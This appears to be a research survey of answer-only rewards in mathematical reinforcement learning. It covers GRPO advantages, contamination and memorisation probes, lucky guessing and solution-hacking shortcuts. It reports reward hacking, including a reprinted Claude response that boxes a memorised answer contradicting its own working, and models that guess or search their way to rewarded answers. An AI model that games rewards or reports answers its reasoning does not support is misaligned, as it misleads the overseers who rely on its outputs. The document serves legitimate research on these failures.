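# Answer-only rewards in mathematical reinforcement learning: memorised answers, lucky guesses and the checks against them

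## How a reward for the final answer works, and what it leaves unchecked

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a large language model attempts problems, a program decides whether each response earns a reward, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a large amount of text, much of it from the web. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second network called a reward model to score responses roughly as human raters would. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function.

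In mathematics, the reward is usually an answer-only reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 if it does not. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the answer, does not affect the reward. A model that remembers the answer from its pretraining data, or guesses it, gets the same reward as a model that works it out. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the standard interpretation of RLVR's success assumes that the gains come from better reasoning. Whether that is true depends on how often models are rewarded for answers they remembered or guessed.

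### One training step

One problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. This happens exactly when n divides 24. Seven of the eight divisors of 24 are greater than 1, so the answer is 7.

The model first writes several complete responses to the problem, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 per training step. The example below uses eight rollouts.

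A program then pulls the final answer out of each rollout. The prompt normally asks for the answer in a fixed place, such as a box. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) describes a simple procedure that takes the final boxed answer, or the last non-empty line if there is no box, converts it and the reference to a standard form, and compares the two as strings. A response with no readable answer gets 0. The checker in *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully documented open model, instead compares the two in SymPy, a computer algebra library that can recognise different ways of writing the same number.

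A checker that compares strings can reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Most errors are rejections of right answers. In another study cited in the survey, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. A reward of 1 is therefore good evidence that the final answer is right.

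The next step turns the rewards into advantages, numbers that set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each rollout. Most open reasoning models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that scores each rollout against the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose three of the eight rollouts end in 7. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. A right answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. (This uses the population standard deviation, the form that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The sample version gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

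| Rollouts | What the model writes | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists the divisors of 24 and leaves out 1 | 7 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Restates the problem, then jumps to an answer it remembers | 7 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | Makes various mistakes, such as counting 1 as well | 8, or another wrong number | 0 | −0.77 |

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A clipping term limits the size of the change. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of the whole rollout. Training therefore reinforces the reasoning along with the answer, although only the answer determined the reward. In the table, the rollout that jumps to the answer from memory receives the same advantage as the two that derive it. A rollout that finds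 all eight divisors but fails to exclude 1 receives −0.77, the same as a rollout of gibberish.

Developers have changed many details of this recipe. Some give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, which does not change the advantages because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Olmo 3* omits this division because it inflates the advantages on problems that the model solves nearly always or nearly never. Its formula would give +0.625 and −0.375 here. It also discards groups in which every rollout earned the same reward, since all the advantages are then zero and the model learns nothing from them. None of these changes separates a recalled answer from a derived one, because two rollouts in a group with equal rewards still have equal advantages.

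### Why developers left the reasoning alone

DeepSeek's researchers deliberately based R1-Zero's reward on final answers, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". They also skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage of imitating example responses, because they hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. For reasoning tasks they avoided learned reward models, including those that score individual steps. In their experience, such models lead to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds responses that score well without being good, and retraining them takes a lot of computation. The results made the approach popular. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

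Gupta and Joshi describe answer-only rewards as attractive in practice because they take little computation, need no human annotation, and are widely assumed to be hard to game. *Euston* (September 2026) gives two reasons for using such a reward in a much smaller project. Its reward compares a boxed "True" or "False" with a label and calls no other model, so there is no judge model for the trained model to flatter, and anyone with the data and the random seed can repeat the run exactly.

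When a reward depends only on the final answer, a model cannot get it by writing persuasive prose around a wrong number. But it can get the reward without a proof, for example by remembering that the answer is 7. A more accurate checker would not help, because 7 is the correct answer and the checker is right to accept it.

"Unconstrained reasoning" in this setting means text that has no effect on the reward. The model may write a derivation, a false start, a recollection or nothing useful at all before the box. DeepSeek did add a format reward to R1-Zero, but it only checks that the reasoning sits between the designated tags. For the later model, R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, after R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. Both rewards depend on the text of the reasoning and neither depends on its logic. (Process rewards, which score the steps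 themselves, are the main alternative.)

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of a flawed positive: a rollout whose final answer matches the reference but whose reasoning contains at least one logically invalid step, such as a guess or a leap over missing argument. Wen and colleagues require valid reasoning to be "logically accurate and complete", and the bare jump to 7 fails that test because it gives no argument. Many papers call a flawed positive a "false positive", which is confusing because that term also refers to a wrong answer that a checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a flawed positive is an error depends on the aim. A designer who cares only about right answers would not count it as one.

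Flawed reasoning and unearned reward overlap but are not the same. A model that has memorised a full worked solution can recite it, so that every step is valid although the model derived nothing, and reading the steps cannot expose the recitation. A rollout may also contain one careless slip that later steps happen to cancel. Reading the steps can expose that slip, but a strict reader will then mark the rollout as flawed although most of the work was sound.

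How many rewarded rollouts are flawed depends on quantities that one can write down. The reasoning in a rollout is either valid or invalid, so the chance of a reward is the sum of two cases, a split that Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) use in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*:

P(reward) = P(right | valid) × P(valid) + P(right | invalid) × P(invalid)

The vertical bar means "given". The flawed share of the rewarded rollouts is the second product divided by the whole sum.

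Suppose a model reasons validly in 10% of rollouts on a hard problem, and valid reasoning leads to the right final answer 95% of the time, with the rest lost to slips in the last line or the formatting. Rollouts with valid reasoning and a right answer then make up 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all rollouts. If the problem has four answer options and the model guesses blindly in the other rollouts, those with invalid reasoning and a right answer make up 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5%. Invalid reasoning therefore accounts for 0.225/0.320, or about 70%, of the rewarded rollouts. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of answer, and for an easier problem on which the model reasons validly in half of rollouts.

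| Kind of answer | Chance that invalid reasoning still ends in the right answer | Flawed share, 10% valid | Flawed share, 50% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 0 to 999, blind guess | 0.001 | about 1% | 0.1% |
| Four options, blind guess | 0.25 | 70% | 21% |
| True or false, blind guess | 0.5 | 83% | 34% |
| Any kind, answer remembered nine times in ten | 0.9 | 90% | 49% |

The true-or-false row describes a real training setup, since *Euston* trained a model on such labels. The top row shows why developers prefer problems with open numerical answers, but it somewhat understates the chance of a lucky guess. Failed reasoning is seldom a uniform guess, because partial work narrows the candidates and a small number like 7 is easier to hit than 613. The bottom row matters most for contamination. An open answer format protects against guessing because there are so many possible wrong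 answers, and that protection disappears once the model has memorised the right one.

The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning also falls as the model gets better at a problem. It is highest on the hardest problems, where valid reasoning is still rare.

The model learns from the penalties for wrong answers as well as the rewards for right ones, which provides an argument in favour of answer-only rewards. Wen and colleagues prove that, with a large enough group, the average advantage is positive for valid reasoning and negative for invalid reasoning, provided that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often. In the four-option example, the overall success rate is 0.32, and the average advantage is about +1.35 for valid rollouts and −0.15 for invalid ones. The quarter of invalid rollouts that reach the right answer by luck get +1.46 each, but the other three quarters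 get −0.69 each, so the average for invalid rollouts is negative.

Answer-only training can improve reasoning without checking it, provided that valid reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than invalid reasoning. If the model recalls the answer 95% of the time whatever it writes beforehand, both kinds of reasoning succeed equally often and training favours neither. If recall is more reliable than the model's own derivations, training favours the invalid reasoning.

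### Where contamination enters

Contamination usually means that a model's training data includes benchmark problems, answers or solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has two training stages and a separate test, and the kind of damage that overlapping data does depends on which two of the three share it.

**Benchmark problems in the pretraining data** inflate test scores both before and after reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only the first 40% of the perfect-power problem above. The model wrote out the rest of the question word for word and then answered 7. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them exactly, against 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning can then raise the score further by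 making such memorised text easier to retrieve. Yan and colleagues propose this mechanism for some puzzling gains from uninformative rewards.

**Reinforcement-learning problems that also appeared in the model's pretraining data** distort training, because the model can earn the reward by recall. This can happen even when the benchmark is clean, and removing every test problem from the training set doesn't fix it. Such overlap is probably common. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million training problems from public RLVR datasets and attributed over 99.7% of them to 20 original sources, such as books, websites and competitions. Web-scale pretraining collects public material of that sort, although the paper traced only the RLVR datasets and their sources, not pretraining data.

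GRPO limits the harm from memorisation when the model recalls a problem's answer in every rollout, because the rewards in the group are then identical and produce no update. *Olmo 3* went further for its 7-billion-parameter model, dropping problems that the model already solved in more than 62.5% of trial rollouts. This filter removes thoroughly memorised problems along with easy ones, but it keeps half-remembered problems, on which a lucky recall earns a large advantage.

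If benchmark problems appear in the reinforcement-learning set, the model trains on questions it will later be tested on. Huang and colleagues compared public datasets with 14 mathematical benchmarks and counted 36,148 leaked instances; some datasets had included whole benchmarks. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) audited sixteen open collections and found far fewer. The most reliable cleaning rule in that audit removed 1,314 of 1,673,514 items. The two counts cover different datasets and benchmarks, and they define a match differently. Huang and colleagues counted problems whose text was at least 90% similar by an automatic measure, while Xin's rule relied largely on a language model's judgement of whether two problems were the same.

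*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public problems with answers but no written solutions, reproduced a number of those problems verbatim in a sample of 100,000 texts. The paper describes this as surprising given how the training objective works. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a Qwen 2.5 base model, which may have memorised some of the problems before reinforcement learning began. The verbatim copies alone cannot show at which stage the problems were memorised.

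## How a memorised answer earns the reward

A model that remembers an answer can write working that leads to a different number and still box the correct answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reprints such a response to a problem from the 2025 AIME. Contestants must find the probability that a randomly chosen subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is nonempty and that the least common multiple of its members is 2025. They write the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and submit m + n.

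Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies when at least one member is divisible by 3⁴ and at least one by 5². Twelve of the divisors are not divisible by 3⁴, ten are not divisible by 5², and eight are divisible by neither. The number of qualifying subsets is therefore

32,768 − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the right answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

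The model also reached 27,904. It had attached 2¹² and 2¹⁰ to the wrong factors, but this did not change the total. It then mistakenly subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the formula had already removed because it contains no multiple of 3⁴. This left 27,903/32,768, which the model correctly confirmed is in lowest terms. On the last line it wrote 27,903 + 32,768, which equals 60,671, but it boxed 237.

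Neither 109 nor 128 appears in the response, and the separate thinking section before it contains only the factorisation of 2025. Anthropic read the jump as a sign of memorisation. It searched its training data and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that its filters had missed. The dates also fit, since the contest took place in February 2025 and the model's web data ran to May. The transcript alone would be weaker evidence, because the model might have reduced 27,904/32,768 to 109/128 without writing it down, but the AIME material in the training data makes memorisation the more likely explanation.

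This response comes from an evaluation, but an answer-only checker would also give it a reward of 1 in training. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for the problem and makes the same slip in all of them. Six rollouts box 60,671, which follows from their working, and two box the remembered answer, 237. The mean reward is 0.25, so GRPO gives the two rollouts with the remembered answer an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each. These advantages add up to zero, so training has little net effect on the slip, which all eight rollouts share. The rollouts differ in the last line, and there training makes the model more likely to replace the result of its working with the remembered answer.

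### Completing a problem from its opening words

Outside researchers usually cannot search a model's training data, as Anthropic could with its own, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. In the partial-prompt test of Wu and colleagues, the model receives the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each benchmark problem's text and continues it, always choosing the most probable next token. The test measures the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduces exactly and the share for which its continuation contains the right answer. A model that has never seen a problem can only guess the missing numbers and conditions, so frequent exact completions point to memorisation.

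The table shows how often three models completed a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC, the contest that leads to the AIME | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
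| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME. The 2024 and 2025 contests make the best comparison because the AIME keeps its format and style, so skill at imitating contest problems would help equally in both years. Given the full text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 problems from 2024 and five of the 30 from 2025. Given only the first 40% of each problem, it still produced four right answers for 2024 but none for 2025.

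MinervaMath fits this account less well. It dates from 2022, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems. Yan and colleagues still treat it as contaminated, because the model's score on it rose sharply during training with uninformative rewards. The model may have memorised some of the answers without the wording of the problems, or the rise may have another cause.

The length of the fragment also matters, because the end of a problem can be easy to guess. With 80% of the text visible, even Llama3.1-8B completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, probably because many AIME problems end in a stock phrase such as "Find m + n". Shorter fragments make the missing text harder to guess. From the first 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of MATH-500, against 0.6% for Llama3.1-8B.

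The score for right answers is harder to interpret than the score for exact completions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama3.1-8B 2.4%. But Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly when given the full problems, so it was unlikely to do well on fragments. Its instruction-tuned version, a fairer control, solved 43.6% of the full problems and still answered 15.0% correctly from the first 60%. Either Llama also remembers some of MATH-500, or a capable model can sometimes guess the missing text, or guess the answer by luck when it is a small number. Some of Qwen's right answers on fragments probably have the same explanation.

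Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test on more models and found that larger models had memorised more. Among the Qwen3 base models, the share of MATH-500 problems completed exactly from their first 60% rose from 6.4% at 0.6 billion parameters to 39.8% at 14 billion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 41.2%, 13 points below what Wu and colleagues reported for the same model, benchmark and cut-off. The percentages evidently depend on details of the set-up, but the gap between Qwen and Llama is far larger than this 13-point difference.

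Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are good at finishing questions in general. They ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with 80% of each question visible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the question exactly in 12.5% of cases, compared with 19.9% for a Llama 3 model, so Qwen had no general advantage. They acknowledge that the control is imperfect, because the formulaic wording of mathematics problems may make them easier to complete.

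A high completion score is good evidence of memorisation, but a model with a low score may still have memorised the problems. Wu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its chat template, the markers that frame a text as a conversation. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model answered 53.6% correctly without the template and 20.2% with it. Its parameters, and therefore anything it had memorised, were the same in both runs.

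Training that turns a base model into an assistant also lowers the completion scores. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems and 48.2% of the AMC problems. The finished Qwen3-14B completed 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems and none of the AMC problems, probably because it responds to the fragment as a message, while the base model continues the text. Yan and colleagues found a weaker version of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pattern in Qwen3-8B. They found no sign of memorisation in Llama-3.1-8B or in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series.

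The test can also miss problems that a model has seen only in paraphrase, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn 237 from a reworded question and still fail to reproduce the original wording. Some of the AIME material in Anthropic's training data was paraphrased.

### Answering without any reasoning

Knowing a problem's wording earns a model no reward unless it can also produce the answer without working it out. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this ability in a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that they had trained with answer-only rewards. They made the model write a final answer with no reasoning before it, and used beam search, which follows many probable continuations at once, to collect 64 likely answers for each problem. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending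 on the benchmark.

The researchers then looked at problems that the model had earlier got right through flawed reasoning. In some of those responses, the right expression appears abruptly after steps that do not lead to it. The researchers call this a miracle step, and the boxed 237 in the Claude transcript fits that description. The 64 candidates included the right answer for 83% of problems with a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

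Blind guessing cannot explain these rates. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues argue against several other explanations and conclude that memorisation is probably a significant contributor.

An alternative explanation is that the problems are easy enough to solve without written reasoning. The paper argues against this because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems in one attempt, even with reasoning. This is a fair point about AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, but a weaker one about the other two benchmarks in the probe, MATH-500 and AMC 2023. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 68% of MATH-500 and 39% of their AMC set before any such training. The argument also makes an uneven comparison between one attempt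 and a list of 64 candidates.

Another possible explanation is that the answers are easy to guess. Mang and colleagues argue that the model should then do much worse on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be an equation, an interval or a function, than on AIME 2024. They describe the rates as comparable across benchmarks, but the highest is more than twice the lowest, so answer type could still have an effect.

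The model might also estimate the answer from the numbers in the problem. The paper doubts this explanation too, but one of its examples supports it. An AIME 2024 problem about a game with up to 2,024 tokens has the answer 809. The paper's list of candidate answers includes 1,012, 506 and 1,518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024, as well as 807, 808 and 810. A model that had simply memorised 809 probably wouldn't favour the numbers close to it. The list looks more like guesses at a simple fraction of 2,024, and 809 is about two fifths of it.

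Separate evidence suggests that memory plays some part. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest exactly for 21.8% of MATH-500, 33.7% of the AMC problems and 16.7% of AIME 2024, but for none of AIME 2025. The model that Mang and colleagues trained had therefore memorised the wording of a sizeable minority of such problems before their training began.

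The difference between 83% and 63% is weaker evidence of memorisation. It indicates that the model often had the answer without the written steps, but it could have estimated the answer or worked it out silently. Mang and colleagues call the link between miracle steps and memorisation "correlational rather than causal". All four of their benchmarks are older than the model. Running the probe on problems newer than the model would help separate the explanations, because the model could estimate those answers but not remember them.

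### From benchmarks to training rewards

These experiments show that some models are familiar with particular benchmark problems. They do not measure how often models earned rewards by recall during training, so the claim that this is common is an inference.

The inference has some support, because public training sets for reinforcement learning draw on the same kinds of source as the benchmarks. For example, MATH-500 is a sample from a larger collection called MATH, and developers often train on other problems from that collection. Web data that included the 500 test problems with their answers probably included many of the other problems too.

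None of this shows how often recall succeeds on training problems, or how often it succeeds in only some of a problem's rollouts, which is when GRPO reinforces it. The probe by Mang and colleagues comes closest because their model had been through answer-only training, but they ran it on benchmark problems, not on the problems that had earned the model its rewards. A more direct study would run the partial-prompt test on the training problems before reinforcement learning starts, then compare the rewards on familiar and unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty.

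### Recalled answers and recalled solutions

Reading the training rollouts would catch only part of the recall, because a model can memorise the argument as well as the answer. It can learn that a problem's answer is 237 from a page that pairs questions with answers, and it can learn the derivation too if the page includes worked solutions. Anthropic found official solutions in its training data alongside the model-written answers. Wu and colleagues infer that Qwen's training data may also have included solutions, because the model often followed a completed question with a coherent derivation.

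In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only the start of an AIME 2024 problem: "Find the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)". The model supplied the rest, including the term (96 + 144i)/z and the condition |z| = 4, which nobody could work out from the opening. It then substituted z = 4(cos θ + i sin θ) and got a real part of 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ. The maximum is √(324² + 432²) = 540, which is the right answer. Every step that the answer depends on is valid.

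The model had clearly memorised the question, but it is unclear from the text whether it had also memorised the solution. It wrote 336 cos θ in the imaginary part, where the correct term is 504 cos θ. This error does not affect the answer, but it would be odd in a published solution, so the model may have recalled the question and then worked out at least some of the derivation itself.

In another example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only "Find the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) satisfying". It filled in both conditions, a + b + c = 300 and a long expression equal to 6,000,000, then wrote a Python program to search for the triples, followed by the program's supposed output, 601. The model could not run the program, so it generated the output as text. The method is sound and 601 is correct, but the response doesn't derive the number. It neither works through the 45,451 triples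 that a full search would have to consider nor gives the short proof, in which the two conditions force at least one of the three numbers to be 100.

These differences matter if the reward is to depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. A judge who reads the steps can reject the boxed 237, because the line above it adds up to 60,671. The judge would probably accept the program and its invented output, unless the rules required the model to show where the number came from. A fully recited proof would pass even under that rule. Rewarding it would still make the model more likely to write sound mathematics, but the reward would not be evidence that the model could solve an unfamiliar problem of the same kind.

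## How a guess or a search for the answer earns the reward

A model that has never seen a problem can still earn the reward without deriving the answer, either by guessing or by trying candidates until one fits. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of plausible answers. If each guess is right with probability g, at least one of eight rollouts is right with probability 1 − (1 − g)⁸.

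| Plausible answers | One guess | At least one of eight guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 90% |
| Twenty candidates | 5% | 34% |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

One rollout with a lucky guess is enough to produce an update, so with four options, training will reinforce lucky guesses in nine groups out of ten, even if the model can't solve any of the questions.

The middle row is closer to ordinary mathematics data than it may look. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) sorted 7,399 training problems from the MATH collection by the form of their answers. In 24% of them the answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, so a random pick from those 21 values is right 4.8% of the time. The researchers class 56% of the problems as having "bounded" answers, but more than half of those have answers such as larger whole numbers or simple fractions,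 for which they put the chance of a lucky guess at 1% or less.

### Why a lone success counts most

With rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO formula gives each right answer an advantage of √(wrong ÷ right), where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right rollouts in the group. If one rollout in eight is right, its advantage is √7 ≈ +2.65. If seven are right, each gets √(1/7) ≈ +0.38. A lone success on a hard problem therefore counts seven times as much as each success on an easy one. *Olmo 3*'s formula, which leaves out the standard deviation, gives +0.875 and +0.125, the same ratio. The seven successes on the easy problem add up to the same total as the lone one, so hard problems don't dominate training. But the hard problem's total comes from a single rollout, which may have been lucky.

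When the answer could be almost anything, a lone success is probably a rare correct derivation, which is what the model most needs to learn from. Wang and colleagues accept that the extra weight is useful there. On a multiple-choice question, a lone success is more likely to be luck. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, call a question solvable if the model's true success rate on it is higher than that of random guessing. They first treat every success rate as equally likely, then update on the sampled responses. One right answer in eight on a four-option question, where guessing would get two right on average, gives only a 30% probability that the question is solvable. Four in eight gives 95%.

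Schumann and Riezler tested this by sampling 32 responses to each question in AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics problems, and having a language model judge the reasoning. When few of the 32 responses had the correct answer, rarely did any have valid reasoning. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of 2,000 responses with correct answers, grouped by how often the model had answered the question correctly. Responses to the questions with the fewest successes, which GRPO would weight most heavily, helped less than responses to questions with a moderate number. When they scaled down the advantage on questions that were probably unsolvable, reinforcement learning produced more valid reasoning and higher accuracy. Their models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

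Wang and colleagues tried a blunter remedy that gives every right answer the same advantage, however rare. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on MATH. Compared with GRPO, average accuracy rose from 38.5% to 43.1% on four benchmarks with few possible answers and stayed at about 30% on four with open answers. This result fits their account, but DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes the clipping and the sampling, reached 42.8% on the benchmarks with few possible answers. The weight GRPO puts on lone successes may therefore not explain its lower accuracy. The comparison also measures only accuracy, not whether the reasoning is valid, and a model can raise its multiple-choice score by guessing better.

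Training pushes a model towards guessing when guesses earn the reward more often than attempts to solve the problem. If every rollout is a blind guess, luck alone does not teach the model to guess, because the rewarded rollouts differ from the others only in the option they picked, and the right option changes from problem to problem. Suppose instead that half of the rollouts pick one of four options at random, while the other half attempt a derivation that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise ends in a wrong answer. In a large group, the guesses get an average advantage of +0.20 and the attempts −0.20. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the guesses get −0.23 and the attempts +0.23.

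This is compatible with the proof by Wen and colleagues that training favours valid reasoning when valid reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than invalid reasoning does. An honest attempt that goes wrong counts as invalid in their proof, and on a hard problem most attempts go wrong. In the four-option example, the policy that earns the reward most often is to attempt the derivation and guess only when it fails, which succeeds 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the time.

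### What the wrong options contribute

A model can often do better than a blind guess on a multiple-choice question, because some of the options look wrong. Guo and colleagues describe the chance that invalid reasoning still ends in the right answer as a mixture of the two:

P(right | invalid) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the chance that the model picks the right option for some other reason despite its flawed reasoning, for example because the alternatives are implausible. Adding options shrinks only the λ/n term. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, the overall chance of a correct answer falls from 42.5% with four options to 35% with ten. If the wrong options were tempting enough to lower s to 0.2, the chance would be 22.5% with four options.

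To test the effect of the number of options, the researchers trained two models on versions of MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects besides mathematics. On a ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% after training with two options per question and 58.6% after training with ten. But on a two-option test, it scored higher after training with two options (80.3%) than with ten (77.0%). Models seem to do better when training and testing use a similar number of options.

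The strength of the wrong options had a clearer effect. The researchers cut each training question to the correct answer and one wrong answer, either the one the model chose most often (the strongest) or one it chose least often (the weakest). They again tested with ten options. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% after training with the strongest wrong options and 39.9% with the weakest, while Llama scored 53.2% and 49.4%. Randomly chosen wrong options did almost as well as the strongest, at 46.7% for Qwen2-7B and 52.4% for Llama, so the difference comes mainly from weak options lowering the scores. Both models also began to write shorter responses when trained with the weakest options.

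Guo and colleagues conclude that the field has overestimated the importance of the number of options, but their measurements of unearned reward support this less clearly. Going from two options to ten cut the rate of right answers with flawed reasoning from 24.1% to 9.5%, while replacing weak options in a set of medical questions cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. A language model judged the reasoning, and people checked its verdicts.

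Harder wrong options may not help with every model. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared how well models did when they saw the options before reasoning with how well they did when they had to answer without them. Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options. Harder wrong options did not reliably reduce this, and for some models they increased it. These experiments tested models rather than training them, so they do not directly contradict Guo and colleagues. The results may also differ because the two papers chose hard options differently. Guo and colleagues chose options that fooled the model they were about to train, and options chosen with another model generally worked less well.

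### Searching for an answer that fits

A model that can check candidate answers against the problem can try several before submitting one. Suppose each new idea in a chain of thought has a 5% chance of producing the right answer. If the model recognises the right answer when it appears, ten independent ideas give it about a 40% chance of success. If it doesn't, the extra ideas add little, because it can submit only one answer. Search therefore helps most when an answer is hard to derive but easy to check. A large answer range protects less against search than against guessing, since a random guess among a thousand whole numbers is unlikely to be right, but a model can test them one by one.

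*Agon* (2026), which proposes a reward for the reasoning itself, argues that answer-only rewards encourage models to guess or search for the answer on hard problems. Each restart or split into cases within a response gives the model another chance at the answer, and if one succeeds, the reward also reinforces the failed attempts in that response.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often frontier models take such shortcuts, which they call solution hacking. By their definition, a solution is a hack if its answer is right but, at an essential step, a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem was designed to test, so that the solution never independently establishes the answer. They name five main kinds:

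- **Numerical search** homes in on a value by repeated calculation where the problem calls for an analytical derivation.
- **Enumeration** runs through candidates and may stop at the first that fits.
- **Pattern guessing** extends a rule from a few cases without proof.
- **Formula guessing** assumes the form of a formula and then fits or checks it.
- **Answer guessing** proposes a plausible answer, often from memory, and checks only that it is consistent with the conditions.

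In one case of pattern guessing, a model had to find a closed formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that this was a Beatty sequence, which consists of the whole-number parts of the multiples of a fixed irrational number. It estimated that number at about 1.6 from the tenth term, 16, and chose the golden ratio, 1.618..., because it fitted. But 1.61 gives the same first twelve terms and a different thirteenth, so matching the early terms could not establish the formula.

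To get reliable labels, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs examine 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry by three frontier models. The experts judged 35.2% of all the solutions and 45.9% of the mathematics solutions to be hacks. The sample included extra solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged, so these percentages do not estimate how common hacks are. Only one expert labelled each solution, so there is no measure of how often two experts would disagree.

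The researchers then used the labels to build a detector that takes a majority vote of three language models, in which no model votes on its own solutions. The table shows the share of solutions that the detector flagged, whether or not the final answer was right.

| Source of the problems | Mathematics | All three sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and the easiest levels of MATH-500 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
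| Competitions | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions | 41.3% | 37.4% |

Part of the rise comes from weaker models in the two harder tiers. With only the newest model of each family, the figures for all three sciences still rise steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

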